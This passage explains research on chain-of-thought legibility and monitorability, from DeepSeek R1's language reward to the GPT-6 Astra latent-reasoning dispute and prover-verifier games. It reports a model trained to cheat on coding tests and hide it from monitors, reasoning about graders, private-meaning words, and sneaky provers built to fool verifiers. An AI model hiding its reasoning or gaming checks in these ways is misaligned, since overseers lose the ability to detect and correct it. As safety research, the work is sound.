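If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1, so a correct attempt in mixed languages never earns less than a wrong attempt written entirely in the target language. Among correct attempts, the one with the largest share of words in the target language earns the most.

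This reward measures only one part of legibility. A string of unrelated English words would earn the full reward if English were the target language. Rewarding good reasoning steps would be more direct, but DeepSeek abandoned that approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives DeepSeek's reasons: it is hard to define a step or judge whether it is correct, and models learn to exploit a grader that is itself a model.

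The conversational style also came from DeepSeek's examples. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that the human-sounding style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### What readability cost

To measure how much the language reward reduces performance, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it, and reported the results in the supplement to the revised paper, which *Nature* published later in 2025. The model's language consistency declined steadily without the reward and remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. This is a fairly clean measurement of the capability lost to legibility, although the model was about a hundredth of R1's size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another experiment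 on a small model, in which rewarding only accuracy eliminated language consistency and a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

DeepSeek's scores for successive versions of R1 suggest that the readable examples may have cost more than the language reward.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
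| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 scored higher than R1-Zero in programming and slightly higher on AIME, but lower on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop in reasoning scores to the small number of examples. Training took about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and about 41,000 for R1, and R1 also had to learn general writing and conversation. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the table how much of the remaining gap comes from making the reasoning readable.

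### Whether mixing languages helps

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested whether switching between English and Chinese helps models reason. They mainly studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of those to English prompts. When the researchers blocked all English words in its answers to the Chinese prompts but still allowed mathematical notation, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

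Some language switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token, while its two Chinese equivalents each take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Other switches introduced technical terms such as "polynomial long division". The model also changed language entirely when it was stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

On fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, blocking English improved accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that switching languages could help, but that the model did not always switch at the right times. They trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help, then used it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set and 2.9 on the second, although the gains varied a lot between test runs.

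The drop of 5.6 points probably overstates how much legibility reduces accuracy. Blocking words forces a model to write differently from how it learned to in training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may itself reduce performance. In DeepSeek's experiment, the model learned to use one language during training, and its mathematics scores hardly changed. Accuracy on the 500 problems was also about the same for English and Chinese prompts when the researchers blocked nothing. The model almost never mixed languages when the prompt was in English, so it could evidently reason in English alone without losing accuracy. Mixed text is also legible to anyone who reads both languages.

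Reward for correct answers may not cause the language mixing. In Li and colleagues' tests on Chinese prompts, R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of answers and R1 in 27.1%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. However, text in the other language made up 0.82% of R1-Zero's output and 0.38% of R1's, so R1-Zero switched in fewer answers but for longer. Li and colleagues also had each model always output its most likely next token, which may have affected the comparison.

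*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that this kind of training can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that the gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard. Allowing longer reasoning in training could also reduce the gains, even when it improved performance.

### Jose's study of illegible reasoning

Some reasoning is hard to read in any language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score other models' reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output about 3.3. Some of R1's reasoning was complete gibberish. When Jose had a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful.

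The results for R1 depended on which company hosted the model. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code but a different host. Both runs used 100 GPQA questions without the answer choices and sampled three answers to each.

| Result | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
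| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On questions where the original reasoning was highly illegible on average, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the second host's. The most likely explanation is that the original host had set up the model badly, which damaged both its writing and its reasoning. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. GPT-4o had also given bad scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

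Jose pointed out, however, that illegible text could be better than no reasoning and still worse than legible reasoning. The new run compared illegible reasoning only with legible reasoning. The test that kept only the legible parts is evidence on whether illegible text is better than no reasoning, but cutting passages out of any argument can break it, so the test would need a control that removed equal amounts of legible text. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with accuracy, although the correlation was positive or negative for many individual questions.

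### Odd words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, writes strange phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Bad hosting can't explain them, because OpenAI runs the model itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, counted such words in a study with OpenAI. According to results quoted in an online discussion, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, and the odd words were more common on GPQA questions than in tests for scheming.

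The discussion also quotes OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in which Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in place of the English ones, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

A participant who had worked on the Apollo study said that the repetition in o3 seemed to come almost entirely from safety training, which trains the model directly on examples of reasoning. Before that stage, the text contained far less repetition, but words had already drifted from their usual meanings. The participant compared this earlier text to private notes that only their author can read.

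Nostalgebraist replied that even this earlier version of o3 was much harder to read than any other company's model, including R1-Zero and several models more capable than o3. If strange language came with capability, those models should have had it too. The Apollo researcher answered that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable. If so, its readability is weak evidence of what reward for correct answers does by default. Neither could settle this, because companies rarely disclose how they train a model's reasoning.

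### Compression, noise or private meaning

One explanation for odd text is compression. Developers often penalise long reasoning, so a model may learn to replace a sentence with a word or two. If so, removing this shorthand should make answers worse, and spelling it out should preserve accuracy but take more tokens. The switch to "undefined" fits this explanation, but the repetition in OpenAI's models does not, since one transcript contained the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

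Another possibility is that the odd text is noise that training never penalised because it doesn't affect the answer. If a strange phrase happens to appear mostly in correct attempts, rewarding only correct answers will reinforce it even if it contributed nothing. Later models may also pick up such phrases if, as one participant in the discussion guessed, OpenAI trained them partly on o3's reasoning. If the odd text is noise, developers could remove it without losing accuracy. The repetition and the results from R1's second host fit this explanation best.

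The third explanation is private meaning, in which a word consistently stands for something other than its usual sense, as "lack" did for Gemma. Replacing such a word with an ordinary synonym should change what the model does. This possibility is the most serious for oversight, because a reader might misunderstand the text while thinking it was clear.

Words could take on private meanings when a model reasons about tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how a model came to reason more often about how it was being graded or monitored. Such reasoning may not stay legible, according to the version on OpenAI's site. According to the online discussion, the post shows new terms emerging and changing meaning before safety training. It also shows that the word "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning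 in alignment tests. Redwood is also the name of an AI safety organisation, so a monitor that took the word for a tree could miss a remark about who had designed the test.

These explanations can all be true of different words in the same transcript. The Apollo researcher suggested training a model to turn its drifted reasoning back into plain language, which could help to distinguish between them. If the model's answers stayed as accurate with reasoning of the same length, the odd words would have been unnecessary.

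### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could also train reasoning to be useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. If a model is equally likely to accept or refuse a request, the mutual information is one bit when its reasoning always reveals which it will do, and zero when the reasoning reads the same either way.

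To estimate this, the researchers sample several pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

(1 / length of o) × log [ P(o | x, z) / average of P(o | x, z′) ]

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and the average covers all the sampled pieces of reasoning z′, including z. For example, one of four attempts at a programming task might cheat by hard-coding the answers to the tests. If the reasoning in that attempt includes the plan to cheat, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.8 after that reasoning and 0.05 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.24, so the ratio is about 3.4 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning in all four attempts describes an honest solution, the cheating program is about equally likely after each, so the ratio is about 1 and its logarithm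 is about zero.

The reward doesn't depend on correct answers, labels for bad behaviour or a monitor's verdict, so training doesn't teach the model to fool a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward for the most informative attempts, which directs training towards the less informative ones.

A model could still earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "apple" before every cheating program and "pear" before every honest one. The researchers therefore penalise the model when a given piece of reasoning leads to different outputs than it would in the original model. The original model would not cheat after "apple", so using the word as a code for cheating incurs a penalty.

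One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. Further training with the researchers' method changed the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
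| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |

When the model was instead rewarded for longer reasoning, until it reached the same average length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Without the penalty on new meanings, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of programs worked. The rise in working programs doesn't show that monitorable reasoning makes a normal model more capable, because this model had been trained to cheat.

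Another experiment is more informative about the legibility tax. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason briefly, which made its reasoning less complete. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test and on AIME stayed the same or improved, so the tax here was some extra text, with no loss of accuracy. A simple reward for length did about as well, so much of the benefit may have come from writing more.

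Anwar and colleagues designed the method to restore missing information, which is a different problem from poor legibility. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The penalty on new meanings may preserve an unreadable shorthand if the model already uses it, because the method takes the model's existing interpretation of its words as the standard. The method would work best before the meanings of words have drifted, and on models that still need to write their reasoning down.

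## GPT-6 Astra and models that reason without writing

Rewarding informative reasoning helps overseers only if a model does much of its reasoning in text. Models can also work through several steps in their activations, which is called latent reasoning or, popularly, "neuralese". Claude 3.5 Haiku does a little of this when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, because it identifies the state as Texas without writing "Texas". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve far harder problems this way than earlier models. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement comes from the model's design and how much from its greater general capability.

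### What a written word can carry

A token holds very little information compared with the vector that produced it. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits. Writing out that much information would take nearly 4,000 tokens.

These figures are upper limits. Many of the vector's bits are noise or duplicate one another, and ordinary prose carries far fewer than 17 bits per token because the next word is often easy to guess. So the ratio doesn't mean a model would reason 4,000 times better without words.

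The model also keeps the rest of the vector for a while. Attention lets later positions in the text use what earlier positions computed, but the information can only pass from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a 60-layer model works out a result in layer 40 while processing one token. When it processes the next token, only layers 41 to 60 can use that result. If each layer counts as one step, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 unless part of it passes through a written token.

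Writing a token gets around this limit because the model feeds the token back into its first layer. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain can be up to 60,000 steps long. But each token carries fewer than 17 new bits back to the first layer, so all 1,000 carry about 16,600 bits, a quarter of what one vector can hold.

Designers can give a model longer chains of reasoning without more writing by adding layers, but this takes more memory. They can instead feed vectors back in place of words or run the same layers more than once.

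### Feeding vectors back

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced a method called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. For a set number of steps, the model used its final vector as its next input instead of choosing a token, then went back to writing. They trained it on examples of written reasoning, gradually replacing the written steps with vectors. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, without committing the model to one as a written word does. In tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the method did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required exploring many branches, but worse on school mathematics.

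Feeding vectors back makes training slower. A developer can train an ordinary model on every token of a text at once, because the text already exists. A model that feeds vectors back has to compute them one at a time, because each depends on the one before it.

*Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 paper, describes a method that keeps the written token and combines it with the previous token's final vector. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, discusses it in an article on Astra. In a billion-parameter model, the method shortened the reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy. This effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They did not test whether the shorter text was less faithful, or whether adding ordinary layers would also have shortened it.

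### Repeating layers

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes each token's vector through some of its layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs the whole stack twice, for 44 steps per token. It stores weights for only 22 layers but needs about as much computation as a 44-layer model. Its developers found that a third pass improved results only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

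In some designs, the number of passes can change after training. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing ones. With r passes through the middle, it performs

2 + 4r + 2

steps per token, or 132 steps when r is 32. According to Raschka, its score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing sensible endings, mostly levelled off after about eight passes. School mathematics and programming benefited from more. *Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 paper, found that repeating layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. Both results suggest that extra depth mainly helps when each step depends on the last.

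These tests gave the looped models extra computation, so they can't show whether looping uses computation better than an ordinary design does. Two other studies made that comparison. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small learned component decides how many times each token goes through the repeated layers. When both designs were trained with the same amount of computation, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size. At larger sizes, the looped design matched it and often did better, especially when both were trained with less computation. With the most training computation, several results were very close.

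*SMELT*, from September 2026, matched the models more closely. Its looped design runs the middle half of the layers twice, so a 60-layer model would perform 90 steps per token. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the vectors narrower, then added parameters elsewhere to restore the total parameter count. They trained models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent tokens. They estimated from fitted curves that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction loss.

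A developer who avoided this looped design to keep its models legible would need about 7 to 22% more training computation to reach the same prediction loss. This modest increase is a useful estimate of how much extra computation legibility requires, though it covers only one cautious form of looping. The advantage of looping could be larger for reasoning than for prediction loss. The estimate also assumes that looping makes models less legible, which the study did not test. A model with 90 steps per token can still write out its reasoning, and it has to do so for any chain longer than 90 steps.

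### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model using recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that the technique is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

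Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by swearing. Greenblatt had just led Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, he said that a lack of written reasoning would have greatly undermined that work. Some researchers also objected on principle that no company should weaken monitoring for the sake of performance, however slightly, because others would follow.

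Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same week that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's main model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

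If GPT-4 had 60 layers, for example, Astra could perform at most 120 steps per token, whether by looping or by having more layers. It would still have to write something down to complete a chain of thousands of steps. So the reply rules out the most extreme fear, that a model could loop indefinitely without writing. But depth measures only the number of steps in sequence, not how much the model does in each step or in parallel.

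Pachocki also conceded that the chain of thought was getting harder to monitor, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed the growing difficulty to the models' rising intelligence. He was "deeply worried" about losing a method that had no good substitute.

OpenAI's own tests confirmed the decline. Astra's system card, its safety document, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's explanation that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved. According to Raschka, the decline mostly coincided with shorter and less informative reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo found no explanation of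 what the limit was.

Pachocki (2026) set out his wider position on 6 September in the essay *An Alien Mind*, where he recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, lists the essay's main points: OpenAI has invested heavily in monitoring chains of thought, the method is becoming less effective, and Pachocki expects AI to speed up its own development within a few years and wants faster work on alignment and slower scaling.

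The essay describes the intelligence of these systems as "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Pachocki's reason is that a system can be very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, even if it remains worse at others. This claim is about abilities, and a system with very uneven abilities could still use concepts that people understand. The unevenness is therefore not by itself evidence for the alien concepts that Yudkowsky expects.

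### How hard a problem Astra can solve unwritten

Within days of the release, researchers measured what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*). They told the model to give its final answer immediately and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They used 37 benchmarks from their earlier paper, *Think Fast*, and compared Astra's results with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

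| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The two models were given different prompts, and Astra answered each question only once, but the researchers doubt that either difference matters much.

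They also tried to estimate Astra's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. A curve fitted to Astra's results on the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave 2.5 hours, but this estimate is unreliable because the tests contained too few long tasks. The curve was also nearly flat because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks.

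To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes. The new curve corresponds to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

where t is how many minutes the task would take a person. Astra's chance of success is 80% for tasks of a minute and a half and about 34% for tasks of an hour. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 19 minutes of human work in its activations.

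The result depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. With only three of them, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the central estimate was 43 minutes, with a plausible range of 10 minutes to 5 hours. When the researchers dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores Astra's best results. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes. In *Think Fast*, the researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

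The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result using only mathematics, and published its estimates in December in the report by Taylor and colleagues. Without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

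Both estimates could be too high if the models saw some of the problems, or close variants, in training. A model that has memorised an answer can recall it without reasoning, even if the problem takes a student 40 minutes. The risk is greatest with published problems like those in the *Think Fast* benchmarks, so newly written ones would be a better test.

One experiment suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. Adding 500 counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. The numbers contain no hint of the answer, but the model performs computations at each of them before it responds. If Astra had only been recalling answers, the extra computation should have made less difference.

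The counting numbers let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps, because every position goes through the same layers. The gain in mathematics therefore shows that depth is only one of the limits on unwritten reasoning. This makes Pachocki's figure less reassuring than it appears, because a model no deeper than its predecessor could still do much more without writing if it had learned to use its layers better.

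Astra still gains a great deal from writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, when the model can reason normally. Without writing, it fails most sudoku puzzles. In the online discussion of the time-horizon estimate, one reader thought that even four minutes of unwritten planning was concerning. Another thought that competent companies could still monitor a model with a horizon of 15 to 60 minutes, because ambitious long-term plans take longer, but called the trend extremely concerning.

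### Perplexity and design

The strongest evidence that general capability increases unwritten reasoning involves perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N)

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Prediction loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

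OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after initial training on ordinary text were better at reasoning without writing. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains.

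One plausible reason that better prediction leads to more unwritten reasoning is that people leave much of their thinking out of what they write. A textbook may print a problem and its answer without the working. To predict the answer, a model has to work it out or recall it in the forward passes before the answer appears. The first stage of training therefore directly rewards unwritten reasoning, even if nobody designed the model to reason silently.

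Developers have lowered perplexity for years because doing so makes models better at almost everything. If Wang and colleagues are right, it also makes models depend less on written reasoning, so the problem is hard to avoid. They conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

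Comparing a looped model with an ordinary model of the same perplexity would separate the effect of design from that of perplexity. If perplexity alone mattered, the two would reason equally well without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently improves the ability to reason without writing, and that architectural changes such as Astra's reported looping can improve it further.

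This extra effect may be large. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI, gives some of the post's figures. OpenAI had included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which made the model look normal for its perplexity. The post's own trend line, fitted only to earlier models, put Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, about 8 above it on another.

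If these figures are right, lower perplexity alone does not explain Astra's ability to reason without writing. But Astra probably differs from earlier models in its training data and methods as well as its architecture, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it is a looped model. A developer could test whether looping itself helps by training looped and ordinary models on the same data until they reached the same perplexity, then comparing how well they perform without written reasoning. The models in *SMELT* would be a good starting point because they are already matched for size and computation.

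Looping could also make monitoring harder by lowering perplexity. *SMELT* found that a looped model reaches a given loss with less computation, so a developer with a fixed computing budget would get a lower perplexity by using one. Pachocki and Korbak's claim that monitoring would have become harder without any change in architecture is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's claim that looping makes the decline worse. A promise not to use looped models would at most slow that decline.

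The trend weakens Korbak and colleagues' safety argument from necessity, because fewer harmful tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. It matters less for whether general intelligence needs human concepts, because a model that solves a 40-minute problem in its activations may still be using ordinary mathematical ideas. Overseers would have to study the activations to see them.

### What a more monitorable model costs

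One way to get more legible reasoning is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a family of models whose first stage of training used amounts of computation that varied by a factor of 100. The researchers trained all of them with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how monitorable the models were when they performed equally well.

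The advantage of the smaller models fits what the bit calculations show about depth and width. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can stay in its activations.

The smaller model's extra cost comes from how much more it writes. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while one with 20 billion needs 20,000. The totals are

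2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations

2 × 20 billion × 20,000 = 8 × 10¹⁴ operations

In this invented example, the smaller model needs a fifth of the computation per token but twice as much overall. A developer could instead use the extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this would make the larger model slightly more capable than the smaller one, but much less monitorable. It calls the capability lost by choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax, and suggests that developers may have to accept it when the stakes are high.

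The size of this tax is uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the pattern well. They measured capability on the same kinds of tasks they used in training, so the trade-off could differ on other kinds. They also did not account for how long a user waits, which matters because a model writes its tokens one at a time.

More words don't always mean more computation, either. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. Luna still uses less computation overall if it needs less than about 56% as much per token. Raschka argues that shorter reasoning is no cause for alarm, since few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna. But in OpenAI's experiment, larger models were harder to monitor at equal capability, which is some reason to worry.

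Developers can also learn more from a model they have already chosen by questioning it after it answers. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and read the reasoning they wrote in response. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Reading only the replies helped less. The method needs extra computation only for the cases someone wants to examine. OpenAI tried few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

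In the same study, OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not made its models noticeably harder to monitor. Nine months later, it reported the substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. Using a smaller model that reasons at greater length can offset such a decrease, but only for tasks the smaller model can do. If developers keep lowering the perplexity of small models too, those models will also need less written reasoning.

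## Training models to give checkable solutions

Overseers can read less of a model's reasoning when more of it happens in activations, but they can still ask for a solution that is easy to check, however the model found it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write such solutions and measured how much accuracy the models lost as a result. They called this loss a legibility tax, and later attempts to measure or reduce it build on their experiment.

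Their method adapts the prover-verifier game, which other researchers proposed in 2021. The game comes from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
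- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a "sneaky" prover that tries to fool it.

Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For every problem x, a helpful prover h and any sneaky prover s must then satisfy

c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1

if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

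A useful verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts an incorrect solution, and it also has to accept correct ones. Meeting both conditions at once is difficult, though a verifier can meet the first alone by rejecting everything and the second alone by accepting everything.

No real model meets these requirements on every problem, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and convincing, and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks. They considered only sneaky provers of the same kind as the helpful one, because they wanted to know whether one system can rely on another of a given size and training.

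### One round of training

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Half were for training the prover and half for training the verifier. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main run the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. A single model played both provers, and its prompt told it whether to be helpful or sneaky.

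Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples came from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

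Both models then went back to their original weights for the next round. The only change was that the verifier's training examples now included the solutions that had fooled the previous verifier, labelled as wrong, so the sneaky prover had to fool the new one in other ways.

To calculate the reward, the training algorithm sampled several solutions to a problem and subtracted their average verifier score from each score, which gives V′. The reward was then

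R = a × V′ if V′ is above zero

R = −1 otherwise

where a is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first and third solutions are correct, the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct but unconvincing third solution therefore gets a lower reward than the second, which is convincing but wrong.

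The researchers put convincingness first because a reward that put correctness first worked worse. Under the correctness-first reward, the helpful and sneaky provers kept writing in different styles. The researchers suspect the verifier came to recognise these styles and so learned little about mistakes. Under the convincingness-first reward, a tiny network could no longer tell the two provers apart by the last round.

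### The tax as measured

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions and worked through each problem in several ways. Eventually its solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and made about 16,000 judgements in total. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised solutions.

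After checkability training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this as half of the possible gain in accuracy, which implies that the original model was about 40% accurate.

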